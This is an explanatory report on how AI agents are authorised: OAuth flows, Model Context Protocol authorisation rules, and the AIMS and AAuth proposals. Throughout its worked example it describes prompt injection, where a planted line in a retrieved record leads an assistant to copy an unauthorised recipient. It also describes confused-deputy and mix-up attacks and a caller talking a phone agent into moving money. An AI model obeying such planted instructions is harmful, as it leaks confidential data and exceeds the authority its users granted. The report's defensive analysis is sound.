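# Authorising AI agents: why there is no single standard and what layered controls do in its place

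## What it takes to authorise an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The tools might let it search a file store, call another company's service, send email or hand part of the job to a second agent. Authorising the agent means deciding which of these actions it may take, on which resources and under what conditions. Companies have made such decisions about ordinary software for decades, but the systems they built for this only partly fit agents, so organisations make do with a patchwork of controls for the rest.

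### Identities and secrets

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which decides what that requester may do. A receptionist who checks a visitor's passport has authenticated the visitor but has not authorised them to open the filing cabinets.

Programs usually authenticate with a secret, which is a password, key or token that gives access to whoever has it. Many of these secrets are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gave their standard definition as tokens that any party in possession of them can use. A thief who copies one out of a log file gets the same access as the rightful holder, and the service cannot tell the two apart by looking at the token.

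A workload identity is a verifiable identity for a running program rather than a person. Under SPIFFE, a framework for issuing such identities, a central service checks the properties of the requesting process, then issues it a short-lived certificate or signed token. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Workload identity distinguishes these processes. The credential proves that a trusted process is making the request, but it doesn't establish what the process will do next.

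Many organisations have not got that far. According to figures quoted by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% run their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. If ten agents share a key, the key alone cannot show which one deleted a file.

### One OAuth exchange, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a service issue limited tokens to software without sharing a user's password. Before OAuth, people who wanted one application to fetch their data from another often gave the first application their password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, and the user could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

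Take an employee who asks an assistant to compile a report from approved records, have another agent review the draft, and send the result to one recipient outside the company. The task comes from Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey of research on the subject. Before it can write anything, the assistant has to get at the records. In the current revision of OAuth, which Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, set out, the exchange would run like this:

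1. The assistant directs the employee's browser to the authorisation server, the service that decides whether to issue a token and signs it. The link carries the assistant's identifier, the access it wants and the address to which the browser should return. It also carries a "code challenge", a one-way hash of a random string that the assistant keeps to itself.
2. The authorisation server authenticates the employee, perhaps with a password and a second factor, and asks whether to allow the request. The assistant never sees the password.
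3. If the employee consents, the server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code. The code works once and expires quickly, within ten minutes if the operator follows the recommendation.
4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorisation server along with the random string. The server hashes the string and compares the result with the earlier challenge. A match shows that the software redeeming the code is the software that began the exchange.
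5. The server returns an access token. It may add a refresh token, which the assistant can later trade for a new access token with the same access or less.
6. The assistant presents the access token to the records store, which OAuth calls the resource server. The store validates the token, checks what it permits and hands over the records.

The token's scope, a label such as "records.read", determines which kinds of access the token allows. OAuth itself defines no scope values, so each authorisation server defines and documents its own or borrows them from an extension. Two services can therefore use the same label for quite different kinds of access.

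Software can also use its own credentials to get a token in its own name, without the consent screen. That suits a nightly job that accesses only resources its owner arranged in advance. When an agent gets a token this way, no person looks at the request as the server grants it.

Hardt and colleagues recommend sender-constrained tokens, which work only if the software using them proves that it also has a particular cryptographic key. A stolen copy of the token is useless without the key, but an agent that holds both can still use them for the wrong thing.

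Whether the token itself carries the authorised access also matters a good deal for agents. If it does, the authorisation server applies its policies once, when it creates the token, and the records store then only has to check that the token is valid. Services don't need their own copies of the rules, but the access decision is made before the work begins.

### Four permissions for one report

The exchange above gave the assistant access to the records and settled nothing else. Zhou and Zhang mark four points in the report task where someone has to grant a separate permission:

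1. Reading the records requires access to the source.
2. The assistant could analyse the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Sending them discloses company data to that service, which requires permission of its own.
3. The reviewing agent has its own identity and credentials, so the assistant needs authority to share the draft with it.
4. Sending the report releases information outside the organisation. The permission for this has to cover the content, the recipient and the approval that came out of the review.

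Permission at one of these points does not imply permission at the next. For example, someone allowed to read a document may not be allowed to forward it.

In the survey's terms, a grant delegates part of the employee's authority to the agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's limits. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant.

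Even carefully set limits on a permission can be lost before they reach the service that has to enforce them. Suppose the employee allows the assistant to send one approved summary to Alice, the contact at a partner company, and the company's policy system records this correctly. The system then requests a token, but the only available scope is a general permission to send mail. Every component works as designed, but the token doesn't carry the restriction, so the mail service would also let the assistant send the summary to Bob, or send something else entirely.

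Zhou and Zhang write the missing condition as a containment:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives all the effects those credentials and rules allow, α translates the effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Even with a genuine token, a message to Bob is an effect that the credentials and rules allow but the policy does not permit. To keep the allowed effects within the policy, either the mail service must check the recipient or another component must check each action before the request reaches the mail service.

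### Three difficulties that agents add

Ordinary applications lose restrictions in this way too, but their programmers decide in advance which component calls which and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent works out its steps while it runs, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. Zhou and Zhang trace three difficulties to this.

The employee grants the authority before the plan is complete. The assistant may find out only halfway through that one set of records refers to another, or that the local tool cannot open a file. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) criticise scopes for the same reason, since an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand. A grant broad enough to cover these unforeseen actions also permits many others, while a narrow one stops the work when the assistant needs an action that wasn't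 listed.

The usual advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. But what an agent needs depends on the plan it chooses. Suppose it plans to retrieve a broad dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service, when it could produce an equally good report by processing the approved records locally. An administrator could grant only the permissions that the first plan requires and still grant far more than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang therefore want least privilege to apply to the choice of plan as well. If G stands for the permissions in the current grant and A(π) for those that a plan π needs, the agent should look among the adequate plans for one where A(π) ⊆ G. It should propose a wider grant, suggest a more modest result or ask the user only if it finds none. But an agent often has to explore before it can tell which plans are feasible. Zhou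 and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and the rest afterwards, which is sensible, though it brings back some of the approval requests that people use agents to avoid.

A second difficulty comes from the material the agent reads. The grant lets the assistant send the report to the partner's contact, and a trusted company directory identifies that contact as Alice, which is evidence for a choice the employee already allowed. But one of the retrieved records contains an instruction to copy in Bob. That would widen the grant, and whoever wrote the instruction has no authority to do so. The language model receives both the directory entry and the instruction as text. If an outsider planted the instruction on purpose, this is prompt injection, meaning text in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Ibrahim and Li argue that warnings in the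 agent's prompt cannot reliably prevent it once the agent has powerful tools.

Restricting the form of an answer is not enough either. A workflow might accept only "yes" or "no" from some source on whether the draft is approved for external release, but that one word still decides whether confidential data leaves the company. The safeguard therefore has to restrict who may give the answer. OAuth helps little with this, because the mail service receives the same valid token whether the assistant is following the employee or the planted line.

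Permissions can also lapse while work continues. The employee may withdraw the approval after the assistant has queued the message, or the partner may replace Alice. The reviewing agent may carry on with a draft that the assistant has since abandoned. The effect of revocation depends on how far each operation has got. Revocation can block future reads of the records, but copies the assistant has already stored need separate controls. A request already with another service goes ahead unless that service cancels it, and nobody can recall a report that the recipient has read.

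In OAuth, a store that only validates signed tokens may also keep accepting a token after permission is withdrawn, until the token expires. The sample response in Hardt and colleagues gives a token a lifetime of one hour. The store could instead check the token with the authorisation server at every request, which adds a call each time. Neither arrangement helps when a request times out and the assistant cannot tell whether it went through, because revoking the grant blocks a second attempt but does not establish whether the first succeeded.

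Limits that several agents share are harder still. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Each buys one, so both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one reserves the purchase before the other can.

### How a document becomes an internet standard

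Many proposals to deal with these difficulties are circulating. Most are not standards, though news coverage often calls them that. OAuth belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose documents pass through several stages.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status and express only their authors' opinions. They expire after six months unless someone updates them. An individual draft usually has an author's surname in its filename.

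A working group, which the IETF charters for a particular topic, may then adopt the draft. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) describes the usual process. The chairs look for rough consensus, which is clear and strong agreement short of unanimity. The draft's authors then hand control of the text to the group, which can rewrite it as it likes, and the draft reappears under a filename that begins with "draft-ietf" and the group's name. Adoption does not mean that the members agree with the draft's content or that it will be published. A group can work on rival drafts at once, and it can drop a draft it has adopted.

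To go further, the document needs rough consensus in the group, then in the wider IETF, and finally approval from the organisation's steering group. It then becomes a numbered RFC (Request for Comments). Not every RFC is a standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), which is still a draft, separates Informational and Experimental RFCs from those on the standards track. Standards-track RFCs start as Proposed Standards and can become Internet Standards after significant implementation and successful operating experience.

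Software companies do not always wait for the end of this process. The 2012 bearer token specification is still a Proposed Standard. OAuth 2.1 reached revision 17 in October 2026 and remains a working-group draft, yet the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already requires it, as Ibrahim and Li note. A document's formal stage is a poor guide to how many people use it, though a better one to whether its details may still change.

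### The missing agreement

Common protocols for issuing and presenting tokens work, but nobody has yet agreed on a way to express an agent's authority for a task, narrow it, pass it on and revoke it.

Existing standards fall short on each of these tasks in a different way. Core OAuth has no common vocabulary for a permission such as "send this summary to Alice once the reviewer has approved it". A client can ask for a narrower token, but only within the scopes the service has already defined, so if a mail service offers a single scope for sending, the client can't narrow it. Passing authority on creates a delegation chain from a person to an agent and then to further agents or services. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well but has no way of linking several. There is also no shared rule for what should happen to the reviewing agent's work, or to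 the queued message, when the employee revokes the grant.

In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues compared ten protocols, specifications, regulations and guidelines and found none that covered the whole life of an agent's identity. They rated only workload identity as ready for production, and it does not handle authorisation. AIMS, a framework for agent identity that they reviewed as an individual submission, has since become a draft of the IETF's working group on workload identity, though it is still a long way from being a standard (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*).

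People who agree that the gap exists disagree about how much new infrastructure is needed to close it. Otsuka and colleagues want identity infrastructure for agents designed from first principles. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying and extending existing standards instead. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that standards bodies have worked on delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents mostly bring back the old unsolved problems faster and at larger scale. That seems right about delegation and revocation, but less so about planted instructions, since older software seldom acted on instructions in the documents it opened.

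The IETF has not settled the question either. In June 2026, participants in its OAuth working group tried to sort the overlapping agent proposals, and the meeting's minutes include the question "Is it way too early?" (IETF, 2026). In July, a separate session considered a new working group on agent protocols. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, the chairs said that such a group could coordinate with the OAuth and workload identity groups but not direct them. The news site Forkast reported that participants favoured creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that by the autumn the OAuth group was holding a series of meetings on whether some of its long-standing assumptions still hold.

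Organisations that already run agents limit the damage with four layers of control. Secret scanning looks for passwords, keys and tokens left in code or other exposed places, so that their owners can cancel them before someone misuses them. Just-in-time issuance creates a narrow, short-lived credential when a task needs it, instead of storing a lasting one. Monitoring watches for unusual use of a credential, such as a sudden bulk download by an assistant that normally reads a few records a day. Segmentation separates systems, so that an assistant with access to the records store cannot reach payroll from there.

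## The Model Context Protocol and what it leaves to implementers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Before it existed, the developers of each assistant had to write their own integration for every tool or data source it used, such as a company's records or its code search. With MCP, whoever runs the records store puts an MCP server in front of it, and any assistant with an MCP client can send requests to that server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

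Anthropic created MCP and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. MCP's maintainers publish dated versions of the specification rather than standardising it through the IETF, though they take most of the authorisation rules from OAuth.

### Five versions in twenty months

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with support for local servers, which run on the user's own computer. Production tools for remote servers were still to come, according to a timeline by AI Engineer. The first version had no authorisation rules. Skverer (2025) recalls in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that it did not even mention where to keep credentials, and that almost all the sample servers relied on broad credentials that never expire. A local server could work this way because it acted only for the person who had started it,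 but a remote server with many users has to identify whose request it is handling.

The 26 March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025). But that version's specification had clients look for the login and token addresses on the MCP server's own domain, and in its worked example the MCP server was also the authorisation server (Model Context Protocol specification, 2025). A company with an existing login service could send users there, but the MCP server then had to issue its own token and keep track of which login-service token it corresponded to.

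In June 2025 the maintainers moved token issuing and user login from MCP servers to a dedicated authorisation server, according to Parecki (2025), one of the editors of OAuth 2.1. An assistant may connect to dozens of MCP servers, and if it gives one of them a token that the others also accept, a dishonest operator can use that token on the others. The same version therefore required clients to name the intended server whenever they request a token (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025).

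The November 2025 version addressed connections between clients and servers with no prior relationship. An OAuth client normally registers with an authorisation server in advance, but the Model Context Protocol blog called it impossible to register every client with every authorisation server. The March rules had recommended dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself on first contact. As Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, this obliges the authorisation server to store a record for every client that registers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), the November version recommended that clients publish a document describing themselves instead. It also let servers request wider access in stages, so that users did not have to grant everything at the start.

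The protocol's 28 July 2026 version is the largest revision since the launch, but most of it concerns running servers at scale. Each request is now self-contained, with no session tying the client to one machine. The authorisation changes mostly fix details of the existing flow.

### A connection under the July 2026 rules

Suppose the company in the report task has put its records store behind an MCP server that the employee's assistant has never connected to. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what happens when the assistant first tries to connect.

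The assistant first sends its request without a token. The server refuses and points to a metadata document that lists the authorisation servers it trusts. The refusal should also name the scope the request needs, such as "records.read". The assistant then asks the authorisation server for a second document, which gives the login and token addresses and the supported security features. If this document does not confirm support for the code challenge, the assistant must stop. Nobody has to type in an address or paste a key during these steps.

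Next the assistant has to identify itself. If someone has already registered it with this authorisation server, it uses that registration. Otherwise, under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), it should use a web address as its identifier. The address leads to a short document containing the assistant's name and the addresses to which a browser may return a login code. The authorisation server fetches the document, checks that the identifier inside matches the web address exactly, and shows the name to the employee on the consent screen. If the authorisation server does not support such documents, the assistant can fall back on dynamic registration or ask the user for the registration details.

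The metadata document identifies a piece of software, but Dissanayaka stresses that it does not authenticate any particular running agent. Even this identification is weak for programs on a user's own computer. Such a program receives its login code at a "localhost" address on the same machine, and another program there could give the same identifier and wait for the code at that address. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves, so authorisation servers should show users an extra warning.

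The assistant then opens the employee's browser for the usual OAuth login and consent, with two additions. It names the records server as the "resource" for which it wants a token, both when it sends the employee to log in and when it redeems the authorisation code. It also notes which authorisation server it expects to answer, and checks that the response names the same server before redeeming the code.

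The returned token has the records server as its audience, meaning the recipient for which it is valid. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the records server must check the audience each time. Clients must always send a parameter naming the resource, but it restricts the token only if the authorisation server supports it. If a company's login service ignores the parameter, its tokens lack this restriction, and its MCP servers need another way to verify that a token is for them.

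Later the assistant needs to save a note in the store. Its token covers only reading, so the server should refuse again and name the missing scope, "records.write". The assistant then asks the authorisation server for a token with both scopes. If the employee consents, the assistant repeats the original request with the new token. MCP's term for this is step-up authorisation. A client should give up after a few failed attempts. This limit matters with agents because a program that keeps trying can wear a person down with consent screens.

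### Why a server must not pass the token on

The records server may depend on other services, such as a search engine that indexes the store. The Model Context Protocol forbids the server from forwarding the employee's token to the search engine. The server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from the search engine's authorisation server.

Forwarding the token would weaken both services. The search engine would hold a token that works at the records store, so anyone who broke into the search engine could read records as the employee. The search engine would also have to accept tokens issued for other services, so an assistant with a token for the records could query the search index directly and bypass any checks the records server makes.

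A related weakness affects MCP servers that act as a front for another company's service. It is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. The front often has a single registration with the outside service, which covers all the clients that connect through it. Suppose the employee has already approved the front. An attacker registers their own client with it and gets the employee to click a link that starts a login. The outside service finds the earlier approval and may skip the consent screen, so the attacker can end up with the resulting access. MCP therefore requires the front to ask the employee to approve each self-registered client before it forwards the login.

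The ban on forwarding is sound, but it can make queries harder to trace. MCP's core rules do not require the records server's token for the search engine to contain any information about the employee or the assistant. If the search engine logs the query, the log may show only that the records server made it. The delegation chain becomes a series of separate grants, and anyone tracing a query back to the employee has to match up the logs of each service.

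### The six refinements of July 2026

The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate lists six changes to the authorisation rules:

1. Clients must check which authorisation server a login response came from. This guards against a mix-up attack, in which the operator of a dishonest authorisation server gets a client to send it a code that an honest one issued. The attack is more common with MCP because one client deals with so many servers.
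2. A client that uses dynamic registration must declare whether it is a web application or a native one, such as a desktop program. Authorisation servers often assumed the former and rejected the localhost addresses that desktop programs need.
3. A client must tie its registered credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, and register again if an MCP server moves to a different one.
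4. The specification now explains how to request refresh tokens from authorisation servers that follow OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.
5. During step-up, a client should ask again for the scopes it already requested, so that the new token does not lose them.
6. The specification clarifies the web address at which clients look for an authorisation server's metadata.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* says that none of these concepts is fundamentally new and that OAuth deployments have dealt with all of them for years. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the same version deprecates the second, dynamic registration, in favour of metadata documents, although the maintainers have to keep it for at least twelve months.

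The first change is the most valuable for security, but it is only partly mandatory. Clients must check the authorisation server's name if the response includes one, but servers only "should" include it. If a server neither sends the name nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

### What a valid token leaves open

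Even if all of this works and the assistant has a genuine token for the records server with the scope "records.read", the report task still raises questions that the token does not settle.

An employee who asks an agent for a report may want it to use only approved records, but the agent's scope may well cover every record the employee can open. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server work out the required scope from the details of each request, so a developer could define one scope per collection, but the protocol supplies no such scopes itself. If a server names no scope when it refuses a request, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. MCP's maintainers intend that list to be minimal, but each developer writes their own. Access also accumulates over a long job, because each step-up request for further access includes the old scopes, and the specification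 describes no matching step for giving access back when the extra work is done.

The token doesn't limit what the records server does downstream either. To answer a query, the server might send whole documents to a hosted model for summarising, using its own credentials and following whatever policy its operator has written. The employee saw a consent screen for the records server and may never learn that the hosted model is involved.

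To send the report outside the company, the assistant uses the mail system through a second MCP server, with a second token. The audience check prevents it from using the records token there, but it can still read a record through one server and paste the text into a message through the other. If it follows the planted instruction and copies in Bob, the mail server receives a valid token with the right audience and scope. Only a rule about recipients, enforced at or before the mail server, would stop the message.

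Dissanayaka traces this to the moment of consent. OAuth records the user's agreement once, when the authorisation server issues the grant, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user did not foresee. It is up to whoever builds the agent to check that the agreement is still current. The Agentic AI Foundation reports Dissanayaka's suggestion that a background agent should send a notification to the user's phone before a sensitive action and wait for approval.

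MCP has a simpler mechanism that could serve the same purpose. A server can respond to a request with a question for the user, such as whether to delete three files, and the client then repeats the request with the user's answer attached. A mail server could use this to ask the user to confirm every outside recipient. But its developer has to choose to add this check, and the server relies on the client to ask a person rather than let the language model answer.

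Handing the draft to the reviewing agent usually requires a different protocol. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets one agent find another and pass it work. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", a document that describes its skills and the login methods it accepts, which may include API keys, OAuth or client certificates. The calling agent gets its credentials outside the protocol, and the operator of the receiving agent decides what they permit. Agent2Agent specifies less than MCP, which fixes one OAuth flow and ties each token to a server. If the reviewing agent needs another credential during the task, it can pause and request it. But the protocol has no standard way to attach a condition such as "comment on this draft and keep no copy", so the company would have to agree on that separately with the reviewing agent's operator.

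### Optional rules and static keys

Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the sentence that makes it optional is the same in the July 2026 text as in the March 2025 text. Servers that clients reach over the web "should" follow the authorisation rules, and the requirements above bind only those that do. Local servers that exchange messages directly with a client on the same machine should not follow the rules. They instead take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

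The Model Context Protocol specification makes authorisation optional, with decent reason. A public weather server has no user data to protect, so a consent screen would only get in the way. Separate guidance from the project strongly recommends authorisation for servers that handle users' own data or need a record of who did what. But the developer of a payroll server can ignore this advice and still comply with the specification.

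Developers who do implement the rules are building on unfinished documents. The July text cites revision 13 of the OAuth 2.1 draft, which has since been superseded, and the first working-group version of the draft on client metadata documents. Companies that want to manage access centrally can add an optional extension, now stable, so that their own login service controls which MCP servers employees may use.

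In October 2025, Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, tried to find out which credentials servers used in practice. The team collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub through searches that favoured popular projects, then had a language model classify the credentials described in each README file. About 53% of servers used static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Another 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model could not classify.

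The post describes its analysis as covering over 5,200 servers, but about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages are probably based on 3,600 to 3,800. Even if every server in the large unclassified group used OAuth, the OAuth share would reach only about 35%, which would not change the ranking.

The low OAuth share does not show that developers were ignoring MCP's authorisation rules. The key in a README is often the one that the server needs for the service behind it, such as GitHub, which is separate from how an assistant logs in to the server. One of the search terms was the name of the settings file for Claude's desktop application, which probably tilted the sample towards local servers. For many of those, the specification itself prescribes credentials from the environment, where Skverer found 79% of the API keys. The figures are better evidence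 of how many long-lived keys were in circulation, although a company that sells tools for managing such keys had an interest in that finding.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that long-term keys persist partly because many of the services people want to connect do not support OAuth. Users have to give the MCP server a long-term key instead, and it often ends up in a settings file. Revising MCP cannot fix this for services that offer no safer way to authenticate.

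Skverer's count also predates the protocol's last two versions, so it describes only MCP's first year. Still, the maintainers evidently consider the problem unsolved. In a roadmap that followed the July release, the Model Context Protocol team wanted servers to recognise agents through existing standards "rather than pasted API keys and long-lived tokens". The plans include sender-constrained tokens and a defined path for agent identity and delegation. Kasselman and colleagues also want to extend existing standards before inventing new ones. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap page, last updated on 16 November, postponed the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and calls its plans current thinking that may change.

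## AIMS and the two AAuth proposals: reuse existing standards or write a new one

Engineers disagree about whether existing standards are enough for agents, and three proposals show how far apart they are.

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues set out the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model that builds an agent's identity and permissions from standards that companies already use and others that the IETF is still writing. Dick Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, has proposed a new protocol called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White have a separate proposal, also called AAuth, which extends OAuth to agents that serve people over the telephone. Flanagan, whose December guide covers all three, notes that the two AAuths developed independently.

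### AIMS: the agent as a workload

AIMS treats an agent as a workload, like any other running program. The agent differs in that it calls a language model and a set of tools in a loop until the model or the surrounding code ends the task, but it gets its identity the same way other workloads do.

Most of the machinery comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, such as spiffe://company.example/agents/report-assistant. Here, company.example names a trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same issuer of identities. The assistant starts without any stored password or key. The platform checks, for instance, where the assistant is running and whether anyone has altered its software, then issues a credential that ties the identifier to a new cryptographic key. Both are short-lived, so a stolen credential soon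 stops working, and the platform renews them automatically before they expire.

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF working group turning this practice into internet standards. AIMS gives every agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. The credential can be a certificate, which suits a direct encrypted connection where the assistant and the records store each prove that they have their key. But many companies route traffic through proxies. A proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens another, so the proof reaches only the proxy.

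For those routes, WIMSE has a signed Workload Identity Token. The assistant can send it with a second, short-lived token that it signs itself, containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. A thief who copies the identity token from a log cannot produce the second token without the assistant's signing key.

From here on the assistant uses ordinary OAuth. The employee logs in and consents as before, but the assistant redeems the authorisation code with its workload credential instead of a stored client secret. The access token names the assistant as the client and the employee as the subject. Kasselman and colleagues require the records store to consider both when deciding whether to allow access. If the store belongs to another company with its own authorisation server, the assistant exchanges its token for a signed grant, which it presents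 to that server.

To counter planted instructions, AIMS also requires that the language model never have access to the agent's credentials. Injected text therefore cannot make the model disclose them, but it can still make the model misuse the tools that the surrounding code operates with those credentials, so the rule would not prevent the message to Bob.

The draft says less about the employee's intentions. It calls the task a "mission" and leaves the agent to work out, in a planning step, which permissions the mission requires, but how the agent does this is out of scope. The draft is stricter about approval, and an employee's click on "allow" in the assistant's own window does not count as authorisation. The assistant must then obtain a grant from the authorisation server, for example through a protocol that sends a prompt to the employee's phone. Kasselman and colleagues concede that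 this protocol is poorly suited to confirmations that become necessary halfway through a task.

The Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation specification, partly addresses late revocation. Under it, services notify one another when someone revokes a session or a risk level changes, and the recipients must stop relying on cached tokens. A records store that validates tokens by itself could then stop accepting a token before it expires, but subscribing to these notices is optional.

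According to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*, engineers at Defakto, AWS, Ping Identity and Zscaler wrote the first AIMS draft in March 2026, and contributors from OpenAI and Okta joined later. In July the authors asked the WIMSE group to adopt it. The IETF's minutes show that several speakers supported adoption. One speaker opposed it for now, saying the draft conflated definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret would count. A chair promised a call for adoption.

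The group has since adopted the draft, which Flanagan links to under a working-group name, "draft-ietf-wimse-aims". The draft's July revision was intended for Informational status, not the standards track. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) already adapts the draft to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

### Hardt's AAuth: a signing key for every agent

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is designed to let an agent prove its identity to a service it has never contacted, without anyone registering it first. Each running agent has its own signing key and an identifier such as aauth:planner.7f3c@vendor.example. The server at the domain in that identifier, called an "agent provider", issues a token that binds the key to the identifier. The agent signs every request with its key, so the protocol uses no bearer tokens.

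In the simplest arrangement, the service checks the signature and applies its own rules about which agents it serves. This is meant as a replacement for API keys. The fuller arrangements add a "person server", which the user or their company chooses. It handles consent, vouches for the user and keeps a record of what the agent asked for. In the report task the exchange could run like this:

1. The assistant asks the employee's person server for a "person token" addressed to the records store. The token identifies the employee by a pseudonym, which should be different for each service, and grants no access.
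2. The assistant presents the person token to the store and requests the records. The store returns a signed "resource token" that describes the access required.
3. The assistant takes the resource token to the person server, which may ask the employee to consent. The employee can put questions to the assistant before answering.
4. The person server issues an "auth token", which contains the agreed scope and works only with the assistant's key.
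5. The assistant signs its request, attaches the auth token and receives the records.

If the records store has a policy server of its own, the person server obtains the auth token from there and passes it on.

In OAuth, a service only checks the tokens it receives. In Hardt's AAuth, the records store also signs a statement of what the assistant wants, so an attacker cannot substitute another service partway through. The store does not learn which agent it is dealing with, however, because none of the tokens it reads in this exchange contains the agent's identifier. Hardt wants users to be able to change agents without losing their history at a service, and wants to stop services from favouring or banning particular products. AIMS requires the agent to be identified to the store, which could then refuse an assistant with a record of bad behaviour. Under Hardt's fuller arrangements, the store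 would need a policy server to do this, because the agent's token reaches that server.

AAuth represents the employee's intentions as a mission, a plain-language description of the work with a list of tools. The agent proposes the mission and the employee approves it. The person server logs each request the agent makes under the mission and compares new requests with the description and the log. The description could easily include an instruction such as "Send this summary to Alice once the reviewer has approved it".

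Hardt keeps missions in prose because attempts to make such permissions machine-readable have not scaled. One OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe an action in detail, but the client and the service must first agree on a data format for each kind of action. User-Managed Access, an earlier scheme for sharing across organisations, stalled because the parties could not agree on what its permissions meant. Because missions are in prose, either the employee or another AI agent has to judge whether each request fits the mission. Hardt expects it to be the agent more often.

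This gives less control than it seems. The list of approved tools is only a record, since nobody outside the agent can observe which local tools it uses. Hardt calls the auth token "the only hard control AAuth offers". If the mail service still has one scope for sending, the person server can grant or refuse a token for that scope, but it does not see who each message is addressed to. The justification the employee reads also comes from the assistant, which may have written it after reading the planted line about Bob. Hardt requires consent screens to visibly distinguish the service's statements from the agent's, which helps an attentive reader.

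The draft reached revision 11 on 25 September 2026 and is still an individual submission. It lists four implementations and describes all of them as exploratory. According to Flanagan, it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. It has not become a standard there or at the IETF.

### Rosenberg and White's AAuth: agents on the telephone

*AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses a narrower problem. Customer-service agents often talk to people by phone or text message, which have no browser to show OAuth's login and consent screens. Older phone bots instead used a service account that could access every customer's data. The bot asked for some personal details, looked up the customer, and sent the customer's account number with each request.

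That was tolerable while programmers decided in advance what the bot would do. But a language model may give a pharmacy system the wrong patient's identity, or a caller may persuade it to move money out of someone else's account, and the service account would permit both.

Under the proposal, the agent no longer needs such an account. It collects, for example, the caller's full name, date of birth and the last four digits of their social security number, and sends them to the authorisation server. If all the details match one customer, the server issues a token for that customer alone. If the model has garbled the date of birth, the combination most likely matches no customer, and the server refuses the request.

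The protection depends on how few of the possible combinations belong to real customers. At a company with a million customers, about a hundred will share any given four digits, but it would be rare for one of them to also have the caller's name and the garbled date.

This should work well against the model's own errors, but it does much less against an impostor, who can give stolen details to the agent just as they could to a human operator. Rosenberg and White also warn against relying on public facts, because a model may have learned a famous patient's birthday from its training data.

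A human operator must approve riskier actions, such as a transfer of funds. The agent sends the authorisation server the scopes it wants and a written reason. The server fetches a plain description of each scope from the service concerned, shows everything to the operator and checks the operator's identity, while the agent waits for the token. White (2025) had already suggested in May, in *AAuth*, that agents should supply a reason and that scopes should come with descriptions in ordinary language. The agent writes the reason, which is the only record of the user's intentions, so it has the same weakness as Hardt's justification.

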